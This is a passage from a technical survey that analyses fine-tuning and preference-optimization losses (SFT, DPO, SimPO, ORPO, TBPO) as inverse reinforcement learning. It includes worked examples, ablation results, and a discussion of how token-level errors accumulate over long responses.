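Wang and colleagues match distributions under total variation, with a KL penalty toward the reference model instead of an entropy bonus. They take the conjugate to be $f^*(t)=t$ and substitute the implicit reward, which is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus the soft value of the prompt. The soft value cancels, leaving β times the log-likelihood and a term that depends only on the reference model. They conclude that SFT is the total-variation case of inverse reinforcement learning.

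However, the conjugate of total variation equals $t$ only when $t$ is between −½ and ½, as Nowozin and colleagues state. Wang and colleagues omit this limit, which changes the divergence to the one that is infinite unless the distributions match. Their derivation is therefore the same as that of Li and colleagues with a different regularizer.

The limit also bounds the reward. If each response in the example is treated as a single action, the rewards of any two responses can differ by at most 1. Matching the demonstrators' policy requires a reward for AB that is 1.386β higher than for the other responses, which is possible only if β is at most 0.72. At β = 1, the best policy is the one for a reward advantage of 1, and it writes AB with probability 0.232 instead of the demonstrators' 0.308. Its total variation from the demonstrators is 0.076 and its KL penalty is 0.073, for a total of 0.149.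 An exact match would have a total of 0.164, all from the KL penalty.

The equivalence with SFT holds among policies whose implicit rewards fit within the bounds. Fewer policies meet this condition as responses get longer, because log ratios add up over tokens. If the total log ratios of a model's possible responses differed by 50, β would have to be 0.02 or less for the implicit rewards to fit.

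The missing bound also explains why the KL penalty of Wang and colleagues does not restrain SFT. An infinitely strict divergence allows only one policy, however far that policy is from the reference model, so the penalty cannot change the result. With actual total variation at β = 1, the penalty moves AB from 0.308 to 0.232.

### Is the reward at least as stable as the policy?

Li and colleagues also prove a theorem that they use to justify training on rewards from an SFT model. Let $\psi$ be a penalty on the reward, $\hat r(\pi)$ the best reward against a policy π, and $r^\star$ the reward at the solution of the min-max problem. If ψ is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as fast as a parabola with curvature μ, then

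$$\|\hat r(\pi)-r^\star\|\le\frac{1}{\mu}\|\rho_\pi-\rho_E\|_*,$$

where the two norms are a matching pair. A policy close to the demonstrators would therefore guarantee a reward close to the right one.

This theorem cannot apply to SFT, because the equivalence with SFT holds only without a penalty. In that case μ is zero and the bound is infinite, as the unlimited reward for AB illustrates.

The proof also assumes that the policy at the solution matches the demonstrators exactly. The slope of the penalty at $r^\star$ equals the difference between the two occupancy measures, so an exact match would make the slope zero and $r^\star$ the reward that minimizes the penalty. If the penalty is half the sum of squared rewards, that reward is zero everywhere. The optimal policy in the example would then write all four responses equally often, but the demonstrators don't. The assumption holds only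 for demonstrators who are optimal under the reward that minimizes the penalty. Measuring the policy's error from the solution's policy instead of from the demonstrators would fix the inequality.

Even the repaired version concerns a different reward from the one Li and colleagues extract. With the same squared penalty, the best reward for B after A is 0.208 against the reference model and 0 against a model that has learned to match the demonstrators. The log ratio between the fitted model and its reference is 0.916 for the same token. The theorem's best reward goes to zero as fine-tuning succeeds, while the log ratio measures what fine-tuning changed. Whether log ratios make a useful training signal therefore has to be tested experimentally.

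### What happened in training

Wulfmeier and colleagues compared the temporal-difference penalty with plain likelihood on summarization, mathematics and translation. With T5 models, they found small gains in quality and larger gains in diversity, which they measured by how much a model's outputs overlap. An entropy bonus added to ordinary SFT did not reproduce these gains, and at a strength of 0.1 it ruined a large model's summaries.

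The strength of the penalty affects the English-to-German translation results. These are BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation.

| λ | Test score |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain likelihood) | 32.34 |
| 0.05 | 34.84 |
| 0.1 | 34.51 |
| 0.3 | 34.79 |
| 0.5 | 34.63 |
| 0.7 | 35.68 |
| 0.9 | 34.35 |
| 1.0 | 33.69 |

The smallest penalty produced most of the gain, and larger penalties showed no clear trend. The method added about 30% more computation for the largest T5 model but little for the smallest, where an update took 196 milliseconds compared with 189 for likelihood. Adding text sampled from the model during training improved quality slightly and increased diversity considerably.

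Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested whether the learned rewards tracked quality. With 10% of the model's own samples mixed in, the total reward of a response had a rank correlation of 0.64 with a standard summarization score and 0.43 with the translation score, but only 0.17 with whether a mathematics answer was correct. For plain likelihood, all the correlations were close to zero. This doesn't show that SFT learns nothing about quality, because without discounting, the reward they calculated adds up to the response's log-probability plus the prompt's soft value. Likelihood training leaves that value arbitrary, and it could easily outweigh the rest of the score.

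Wang and colleagues mainly tested the theory by lowering the SFT learning rate, as described earlier. This raised win rates after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, but that result does not by itself confirm the theory. The gains also did not extend to every method. With SimPO, another preference method, the same Mistral model's score on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, fell from 22.6% to 14.9%.

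A more direct test replaced the SFT loss with losses derived from divergences that keep the KL term. The table lists length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Llama, before DPO | Llama, after DPO | Mistral, before DPO | Mistral, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT at the lower learning rate | 6.3 | 19.4 | 6.7 | 21.5 |
| Chi-squared | 5.1 | 20.1 | 6.2 | 23.1 |
| Squared Hellinger | 4.8 | 19.6 | 6.5 | 23.6 |

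The new losses produced slightly worse models before DPO and slightly better ones after it. The direction of these changes fits the theory, but the gains for Llama are under one point, and for both models they are smaller than the gain from lowering the learning rate. The connection to the theory is also loose, because the chi-squared loss that Wang and colleagues print omits the soft value of the prompt, which their general formula subtracts. Without that term, a model can lower its loss by raising all the logits at the prompt by the same amount, which leaves its probabilities unchanged.

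## Rewards implied by preference losses with and without a reference model

Much fine-tuning data consists of comparisons, in which someone marks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers can train a separate reward model on these choices and then run reinforcement learning. They can also skip both steps and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using one of several losses. Each of these losses contains a formula that expresses a reward in terms of the language model's probabilities, but only some of the losses produce a model that is optimal for that reward.

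### Direct preference optimization

The usual model of pairwise choice dates from a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry. It assumes that a person who compares two responses with rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$ prefers the first with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}}=\sigma(r_1-r_2),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

This is a Boltzmann policy with two options and a temperature of 1. Fitting a reward to the annotator's choices is therefore maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, with those choices as the demonstrations.

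Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, replaced the reward in this formula with the log-ratio readout, $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ appears twice and cancels. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the resulting loss, called direct preference optimization (DPO), is

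$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

This is the same loss as for a Bradley–Terry reward model whose scores are log ratios. Using log ratios does not restrict the reward if the reference model gives every response some probability. Any reward then differs from exactly one log-ratio reward by a constant for each prompt, which the comparisons cannot determine. With real networks, training a separate reward model can still give different results, as a later section explains.

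Each training step raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, weighted by β times the probability that the model currently gives to $y_l$ being preferred to $y_w$. That probability is one half at the start, when the model equals its reference, and shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

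The derivation treats a response as a single action, but Rafailov and colleagues, in *From r to Q*, derived the same loss on the token tree, where each token is an action. They assumed that annotators compare responses by the sum of their token rewards, and the soft value of the prompt then cancels, as log Z did. Because only the sums matter, we cannot tell from the comparisons which token an annotator liked.

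In the original experiments, DPO performed well against PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm at the time. One test used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward, so the researchers could measure both reward and KL divergence. Across 22 training runs of the various methods, DPO earned the most reward at every level of divergence. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's output to human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. Human judges chose DPO's summaries over PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons.

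### What the comparisons determine

If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with the example's reward of ln 4 for AB and 0 for everything else, they prefer AB to AA in 80% of comparisons. With β = 1, the DPO loss on these comparisons is lowest when the log ratio of policy to reference probability is ln 4 higher for AB than for AA. The reference model writes AA four times as often as AB, so the policy that minimizes the loss writes the two equally often.

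With β = 0.5, the log ratios have to differ by 2 ln 4, and AB becomes four times as common as AA. Demonstrations determined only the ratio $r/\beta$, but comparisons determine differences in reward on an absolute scale, because the Bradley–Terry model fixes the annotator's temperature at 1. β then controls how far the policy moves. At β = 0.1, the default that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues used, an 80% preference requires changing the ratio between two responses by a factor of $4^{10}$, about a million. If training stops before then, the reward difference implied by the model will be smaller than the annotators' own.

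The 80% figure requires many choices between the same two responses, but most data sets contain only one per pair. If the data contain only a choice of AB over AA, the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards widens, so no finite reward minimizes it. DPO's formula for the reward comes from the KL penalty, but its loss contains no such penalty. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) makes this criticism and cites a proof that DPO can converge to a degenerate distribution.

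### When preferred responses become less likely

The comparisons between AB and AA determine only the ratio of their probabilities. The intended policy gives each a probability of 0.308, but a policy that gives each 0.05, and BA and BB 0.45 each, has the same loss. Under that second policy, the probability of AB falls from 0.10 to 0.05 even though annotators preferred it. Comparing AB with BA and BB as well would rule out this policy, but a real prompt has an enormous number of possible responses and usually only one labelled pair.

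Researchers call this likelihood displacement, and it is common. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO lowered the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected responses in training and test data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that, of the individual preferred responses whose probability fell in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three.

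One cause is similarity between the two responses. AB and AA share their first token, so its log-probability cancels from the loss. In a network, updates to the second token's probability also change the first token's through shared parameters, and the loss does not correct this change.

The theory also predicts some decline in the probability of preferred responses. Suppose both responses in every pair come from the example's reference model and the annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model. At the exact optimum for β = 1, the average log-probability of the preferred responses is 0.049 below its starting value, and that of the rejected responses is 0.199 below. The preferred response is AB in only 15% of pairs. In the rest, it is an ordinary response that beat another ordinary response, and it loses probability to AB. A fall in the probability of preferred responses therefore does not prove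 that training has gone wrong, but the optimum cannot explain a fall in the probability of AB itself.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a gradient step makes an individual response more likely when that response wins its comparisons more often than the current model predicts. A response that never appears in the data gives no signal. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes displacement to DPO's failure to account for the partition function, and adds a penalty that keeps the total probability of the two labelled responses stable. Log ratios do satisfy the constraint on the partition function automatically when the model's probabilities add to one. But the constraint sums over all responses, so the unlabelled ones can absorb whatever probability the labelled ones lose.

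### Leaving out the reference model

DPO needs a second set of probabilities from a frozen model, which takes memory and computation. The simplest alternative deletes the reference and uses $\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)$ as the reward:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\beta\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big).$$

*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives this loss from reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus. The optimal policy is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, so $r=\beta\log\pi+\beta\log Z$, and the $\log Z$ term cancels between the two responses as before. The model is still the optimal policy for the reward in the loss under this entropy-regularized objective, so this version can also be read as inverse reinforcement learning.

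Because responses differ in length, the entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a uniform reference plus a reward of $\beta\log K$ for each token, where $K$ is the vocabulary size. Each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by $K$, so an optimal policy exists only if the reward falls fast enough with length or responses have a maximum length.

Removing the reference changes the assumption about annotators. *Beyond RLHF* assumes that they prefer a response with odds given by a power of its probability under an ideal language model, and proves that the loss above recovers that model, with an error that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ comparisons. The proof requires the ideal model to be among the candidates and the compared responses to cover what that model would write. It also omits the KL penalty that the method adds in practice.

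In the example, the policy fitted to the demonstrations writes AA and AB equally often. If annotators' preferences followed this policy's probabilities, they would choose AB over AA half of the time. If their preferences followed the log ratios of its probabilities to the original reference model's, with β = 1, they would choose AB 80% of the time. The two losses therefore imply different choice rates, and repeated comparisons could show which is closer to the annotators' actual rate.

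### SimPO: the average over tokens

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, also drop the reference, but they divide the log-probability by $|y|$, the number of tokens in the response:

$$r(y)=\frac{\kappa}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)-\gamma\big).$$

κ is a scale, set between 2 and 2.5, and γ is a margin of 0.5 to 1.5 by which the preferred response should outscore the other. The paper writes κ as β, but it is not a temperature.

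SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length because longer responses have lower total log-probabilities. Suppose a 10-token response has a total of −5 and a 20-token response a total of −8. With the undivided loss and β = 1, the pair gets a weight of 0.953 if the longer response is preferred and 0.047 if the shorter one is, so training pushes 20 times as hard in the first case. Dividing by length gives means of −0.5 and −0.4, so SimPO ranks the longer response slightly higher. DPO starts with equal weights in both cases because every log ratio is zero at first.

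Solving the SimPO formula for the policy gives

$$\pi(y\mid x)=e^{|y|\,r(y)/\kappa}.$$

With κ = 1, this is $e^{|y|r(y)}$. A Boltzmann policy has $r/\beta$ in the exponent, so the length $|y|$ acts as an inverse temperature $1/\beta$, and a 20-token response has half the temperature of a 10-token one.

No single KL-regularized problem has these policies as its optima. To see why, suppose there were one, with a fixed β and a fixed reference. For two responses of the same length $n$, setting the SimPO reward equal to the log-ratio reward and subtracting gives

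$$\left(\frac{\kappa}{n}-\beta\right)\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi(y_2)}=-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}.$$

Unless β equals κ/n, the reference model alone would determine the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, whatever the annotators preferred. β can equal κ/n for only one response length n. The policy can be read as a regularized optimum if all responses have the same length, in which case the regularizer is an entropy bonus with temperature κ/n.

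Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, of 10 and 20 tokens, and annotators have no preference between them. The undivided loss gives each a probability of 0.5. SimPO without a margin requires equal mean log-probabilities per token, so if the short response has probability $p$, the long one has $p^2$. The two probabilities must add to one, so the short response gets 0.618 and the long one 0.382.

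This policy is still optimal for some reward, since every policy is. If $a(y)$ is the annotators' score, that reward is $|y|\,(a(y)+c)$, where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. But $c$ depends on the scores of all the responses, so the reward for one response changes when the score of another does.

The SimPO margin γ makes the two responses' win probabilities add up to less than 1. If the responses tie, each has probability σ(−γ) of winning, which is 0.269 at γ = 1, so the total is 0.538. Meng and colleagues compare the margin to home advantage in sports versions of the Bradley–Terry model, but home advantage belongs to a side fixed before the game, while the SimPO margin always counts against whichever response won. The margin also exaggerates preferences. If annotators prefer a response 80% of the time, the best-fitting reward difference is 2.15 with γ = 1, compared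 with 1.39 without a margin.

### The SimPO ablations

Meng and colleagues tested what each part of the loss contributed. They trained two versions of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. Before this training, the Base version had only supervised fine-tuning on open chat data. The Instruct version was the publicly released chat model, for which they generated new response pairs. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 models, judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for length.

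| Training | Base, AlpacaEval 2 | Base, Arena-Hard | Instruct, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 10.4 | 26.8 | 16.3 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| SimPO without length division | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| SimPO without margin | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |

Dividing the log-probability by length mattered most. Without it, the models wrote long and repetitive text, and the rank correlation between a response's length and its mean log-probability was 0.82, compared with 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. The margin helped the Base model much more than the Instruct model. Raising the margin further lowered the log-probability of preferred responses and eventually made the output worse, so displacement also occurs with SimPO.

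DPO, which uses a reference model, beat the reference-free loss without length division in three of the four columns and tied with it in the other, so removing the reference was not an improvement by itself. These runs do not include a loss with both a reference and length division. SimPO did save about 20% of the training time and 10% of the memory.

Meng and colleagues attribute the advantage over DPO to a disagreement between DPO's reward and the mean log-probability, which they treat as the quantity that guides generation. In almost half of the training pairs that the DPO reward ranked correctly, the preferred response had the lower mean. Someone inferring a reward should expect this disagreement. In the two-token example, AB has a higher reward than AA but the same probability. Ordinary sampling does not follow the mean either. The model would write the 10-token response above about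 20 times as often as the 20-token one, although the 10-token response has the lower mean.

### ORPO: odds in place of probabilities

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, combine supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference training in one loss. They observed that SFT on preferred responses alone also makes the rejected responses more likely, so they added a term that separates the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{P(y_w)}{1-P(y_w)}-\log\frac{P(y_l)}{1-P(y_l)}\right),\qquad P(y)=e^{m(y)}.$$

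Here $m(y)$ is the mean log-probability of the tokens, so $P(y)$ is the geometric mean of their probabilities. The added term is a Bradley–Terry loss, and its reward is the log-odds

$$r(y)=m(y)-\log\big(1-e^{m(y)}\big).$$

The three reference-free rewards rank the 10-token and 20-token responses as follows, with all scales set to 1.

| Reward | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
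| Sum of log-probabilities | −5 | −8 | −3 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Log-odds | 0.433 | 0.710 | 0.277 |

The log-odds rank responses in the same order as the mean but enlarge the differences between them. The slope of $r$ with respect to $m$ is $1/(1-P)$, which is 1.1 when $P$ is 0.1 and 10 when $P$ is 0.9. This factor therefore amplifies the gradient more when the probability is high, not when it is low as Hong and colleagues write. They also describe the odds as the chance of generating a response relative to the chance of not generating it, but $P$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, not the probability of the whole response. The 10-token response has ORPO odds of 1.54, while the true odds of sampling it are 0.0068.

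Solving for the policy gives $\pi(y)=\sigma(r(y))^{|y|}$. This is not a Boltzmann policy even when all responses have the same length, since $\sigma(r)$ is proportional to $e^r$ only when $r$ is very negative. The SFT term implies a different reward, in which each token's reward is proportional to its log-probability, so training on the complete loss produces a compromise between the two rewards.

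In one ablation, Hong and colleagues replaced the odds with plain probabilities. The mean log-probability of rejected responses then dropped quickly below −4, whereas with odds it fell that far only after the model began to overfit. In another, they varied λ on Mistral 7B. At λ = 0.1, the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses stayed close together. At 0.5, preferred responses became more likely and rejected ones less likely. At 1, both became less likely. The λ = 1 model was worse than the λ = 0.1 model at extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better at open-ended tasks such as role-play.

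How ORPO compared with DPO depended on model size. On dialogue data, a learned reward model scored ORPO's responses above DPO's 41.7% of the time for models with 125 million parameters and 70.9% of the time for models with 1.3 billion. When Meng and colleagues later started both methods from the same fine-tuned checkpoints and tuned each, ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 0.4 to 11.8 points below DPO's across all four of their settings.

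### Averages with a reference

Three papers from 2026 divide the log ratio by response length but keep the reference model. *Limite 1B* (2026), the technical report on a small language model, uses the mean log ratio multiplied by 5. According to the report, differences in length change the reward under the summed ratio in ways unrelated to quality. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the same average and also divides each pair's score by an estimate of the uncertainty for the prompt. This amounts to giving annotators a different temperature on each prompt, which fits the Bradley–Terry model. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* also uses the average, to keep its penalty from reacting to small changes in long responses.

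Averaging the log ratio stops log Z from canceling. If the policy is the KL-regularized optimum for a reward $r$, then

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=\frac{r(y)-\beta\log Z}{|y|}.$$

Suppose that two responses of 10 and 20 tokens both have a reward of 0 and that $\beta\log Z$ is 2. Their per-token averages are −0.2 and −0.1, so the longer response appears better although the rewards are equal.

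The temperature again depends on length. In the *Limite 1B* loss, a reward of 0.5 means an average log ratio of 0.1 per token. A 10-token response with that reward is 2.7 times as likely under the trained model as under the reference model, and a 100-token response is 22,000 times as likely. Averaging may still be a sensible way to train, since summed log ratios tend to grow with length, but the average is not the reward for which the model is optimal.

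### Entropy bonuses in online training

Çağatan and Akgün present SimPO as a form of entropy-regularized reinforcement learning. Their derivation covers only the loss without the margin or the division by response length. They describe these two components as practical additions that preserve the connection, but dividing by length breaks it when the responses differ in length.

Their experiments trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned reward and an entropy bonus divided by length in place of the KL penalty. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where training with a KL penalty works well, every run with the entropy bonus over-optimized, meaning that it exploited flaws in the learned reward. At lower rates, the 2.8-billion-parameter model still failed with every entropy coefficient. The 1-billion-parameter model improved on its starting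 point, but by about as much as it did with the coefficient set to zero. They ran each configuration only once.

A KL penalty pulls a drifting model back toward its reference, whereas an entropy bonus pulls it toward a uniform distribution over strings, nearly all of which are nonsense. Çağatan and Akgün suggest that SimPO avoids this problem because it trains on a fixed set of responses and has a margin. DPO can be written as a reference-free loss in which each pair has its own margin, $\beta\log(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l))$. For AB against AA in the example, that margin is −1.386. Çağatan and Akgün tracked these margins while training the 1-billion model with DPO and found that the batch averages stayed in a narrow range, so one constant might replace the margins reasonably well on such data.

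### Preferences for single tokens

Some researchers want a reward for each token, not just for the whole response. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *TokenRatio*, argue that earlier token-level versions of DPO still assume that annotators compare whole responses, and only redistribute the resulting signal over the tokens. At each position $t$, their method, Token-level Bregman Preference Optimization (TBPO), assumes a Bradley–Terry choice between the winner's token, given the winner's prefix, and the loser's token, given the loser's prefix. In one version, a token's score is its Q-value under the reference model, meaning the average reward if the reference model writes the rest of the response.

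The prefixes usually differ, so their normalizing constants do not cancel. In the example with β = 1, when AB is compared with BA, the log ratio at the second position is 0.916 for B after A and 0 for A after B. The log ratios therefore differ by 0.916, but the Q-values differ by 1.386. The remaining 0.470 is the log of the normalizing constant after A. TBPO corrects for this with a weight that depends only on the two prefixes. One version estimates the constants with a small added network, and the other replaces them with an estimated KL divergence.

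TBPO's target policy differs from the KL-regularized optimum in earlier sections because its Q-values assume that the reference model, rather than the improved model, finishes the response. In the example, the target policy writes A first with probability 0.569, compared with 0.615 for the optimum. It scores 0.258, while the optimum scores 0.262 and a policy that ignores the future scores 0.235.

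The assumption about annotators is harder to defend. TBPO takes the probability of preferring a response to be the product of the token-level probabilities. In the example, this gives 0.569 × 0.8 = 0.455 for AB over BA and 0.086 for BA over AB, which do not add up to one. The annotators prefer AB 80% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues call the method a surrogate and do not claim that better local choices always produce a better response.

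In the paper's tests on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, Llama 3 8B averaged 70.5% with the KL version of TBPO, 67.9% with the best earlier token-level method and 66.2% with DPO. Mistral 7B averaged 61.0% with the better TBPO version and 59.3% with DPO. The two TBPO versions were nearly tied on both models. These gains support token-level comparisons as a training signal, but benchmarks can't measure whether the token scores match what annotators cared about.

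### Which losses still infer a reward

For a preference loss to count as inverse reinforcement learning, its formula should describe how annotators choose, and the trained model should be the regularized optimum for the reward in that formula.

| Loss | Reward in the loss | Does the reading survive? |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Total log ratio to the reference | Yes, with a KL penalty |
| Undivided reference-free loss | Total log-probability | Yes, with an entropy bonus |
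| DPO with length division | Mean log ratio | Only among responses of equal length |
| SimPO | Mean log-probability | Only for equal lengths and no margin |
| ORPO | Log-odds of the mean token probability | No, except for the SFT term |
| TBPO | Q-value under the reference model | In part: the policy is optimal for a one-step problem, but the choice probabilities don't add to one |

The log ratios between a SimPO or ORPO model and its starting checkpoint still give a reward for which the model is KL-regularized optimal, but not the reward that the loss fitted to the annotators' choices. For the two responses that annotators liked equally, log ratios computed with β = 1 and a reference that gives both responses the same probability would score the shorter one 0.481 higher, entirely because of the division by length.

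## How token errors add up over a long response

The equivalences so far hold at the exact optimum of each objective, which no trained model reaches. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the small errors that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) leaves at each token add up to large ones over a response of thousands of tokens.

The dispute began in robotics, where the counterpart of SFT is behavioral cloning. Robotics and language modeling now overlap. For example, *Imitation Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2025) lists words in a sentence, lines in a proof and positions on a chessboard among the things imitation learners predict.

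### The quadratic bound

Suppose a cloned policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the states that the demonstrator visits. The task has $T$ steps, and each step can cost between 0 and 1. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on the total cost $J$ that grows with the square of the length:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi_E)+T^2\varepsilon,$$

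where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy. Along the demonstrator's path, the learner makes $T\varepsilon$ mistakes on average. A mistake may take it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where training gave it no guidance, so a single mistake can spoil up to $T$ steps.

With ε = 0.001 and mistakes that spoil every later step, a 100-step task loses 4.9 steps on average and a 1,000-step task loses 368, about 75 times as many.

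*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a remedy soon afterwards, called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. DAgger first trains a policy on demonstrations. It then runs that policy, asks the demonstrator what they would have done in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the data and trains again on everything. After enough rounds, the data cover the states that the policy reaches.

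A policy with error rate ε on the states it reaches loses at most $uT\varepsilon$ in reward compared with the demonstrator, where $u$ is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the demonstrator can always repair the damage with a loss of 1, a policy with ε = 0.001 loses at most 1 unit of reward per 1,000 steps. If the damage can't be repaired, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is again quadratic in $T$.

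DAgger also counts every disagreement with the demonstrator as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) illustrates the problem with a car near the edge of a cliff, where some disagreements matter far more than others.

Asking human demonstrators to continue a model's half-written text would be awkward and expensive. Distillation on the student's own prefixes uses a larger model instead, at low cost. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, using the student's own prefixes helped mainly when training covered long responses.

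### The argument from 0.999

Exposure bias is the gap between the prefixes a language model trains on and the ones it generates. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) traces the worry about it through several earlier papers, including one by Arora and colleagues (2022) that looked at error accumulation in text generation from the standpoint of imitation learning. It also cites a 2023 talk by the computer scientist Yann LeCun as an example of the view that error growth may be a fundamental limit.

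In a popular version of the argument, each token has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a 1,000-token response is free of errors with probability $0.999^{1000}\approx 37\%$. For 5,000 tokens, the probability is 0.7%.

This calculation assumes that every token is either right or wrong, although most sentences can continue in several acceptable ways. It also assumes that one wrong token ruins the response. If later text repaired nine errors in ten, a 1,000-token response would be sound 90% of the time. The third assumption is that the error rate stays at 0.1% however long the training responses are, and there is a good theoretical reason to doubt that.

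### The loss covers the whole response

Although teacher forcing evaluates the model only on prefixes from the data, the token-level divergences on those prefixes add up to exactly the forward KL between whole responses. This follows from the chain rule used earlier to compare teacher and student models, which adds no extra term for prefixes that the model reaches by mistake.

Suppose each token contributes 0.0001 nats, the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. Over 1,000 tokens the total is 0.1 nats. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of responses:

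$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}=\sqrt{0.05}=0.22.$$

Rohatgi and colleagues use the fact that, on the token tree, total variation equals the largest possible gap in average reward, over all rewards whose total lies between 0 and 1. The model's average reward is therefore within 0.22 of the demonstrators' for any such reward, whatever they were trying to achieve.

In the two-token example, with the 130 demonstrations as the target and the original reference model as the learner, the first token contributes 0.027 nats to the KL divergence and the second contributes 0.137, for a total of 0.164. The resulting bound on total variation is 0.286, and the true value is 0.208. A reward of 1 for AB and 0 for everything else produces a gap in expected reward equal to the true value, since the demonstrators write AB with probability 0.308 and the model with probability 0.1.

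The forward KL also limits how often the model writes something the demonstrators never would. That probability is at most $1-e^{-\mathrm{KL}}$, or 9.5% for a KL of 0.1 nats.

A per-token error rate is less informative than a per-token KL. In both rows of the next table, the total variation at each token is 0.001.

| Model's error at every token | KL per token | Total variation over 1,000 tokens |
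|---|---|---|
| Writes a token that the demonstrators never write, with probability 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.632 |
| Writes A with probability 0.501 where the demonstrators write it with probability 0.5 | 0.000002 | 0.025 |

The first row illustrates the popular argument, whose conclusion is right for that kind of error. In the second row, the model's preferences are very slightly off, and little difference shows even after 1,000 tokens. Log loss distinguishes the two cases, unlike a count of disagreements.

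Under the chain rule, KL still grows with length. At 0.0001 nats per token, a 10,000-token response has a KL of 1 nat, and the upper bound on total variation rises to 0.71. If every token can earn a reward of up to 1, the total reward at stake also grows with length. The bound is quadratic because a longer task has more chances for a first mistake, and each mistake can lose more reward.

A developer also can't determine the KL from a training log, because the reported loss is the KL plus the entropy of the demonstrators' writing, which is unknown and usually much larger than the KL. In distillation, the developer can compute the KL because the teacher's probabilities are available.

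The summed token errors also affect the implicit reward. If the demonstrators are optimal for some reward and the fitted model is 0.1 nats away from them, the implicit reward is too low by 0.1β on average for the demonstrators' own responses. For the model's samples, it is too high on average by β times the reverse KL, which a low SFT loss does not bound.

### When longer responses need no more demonstrations

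At a fixed error per token, longer responses accumulate more error. But if the number of demonstrations is fixed instead, the error per token can fall as responses get longer, because each demonstration contains more tokens to learn from.

Suppose demonstrators write A or B at each position, choosing A with the same unknown probability each time. A learner given $n$ responses of $T$ tokens has $nT$ observations to estimate one number, so its average KL per token is about $1/(2nT)$. The total over $T$ tokens is about $1/(2n)$, which doesn't depend on $T$. With 100 demonstrations, the total is about 0.005 nats.

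Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a general version. Their starting point is that cloning with the log loss is maximum likelihood estimation over whole responses. Let Π be a finite set of candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy $\hat\pi$ with the highest likelihood satisfies

$$D_H^2(\hat\pi,\pi_E)\le\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},\qquad D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_y\left(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\right)^2.$$

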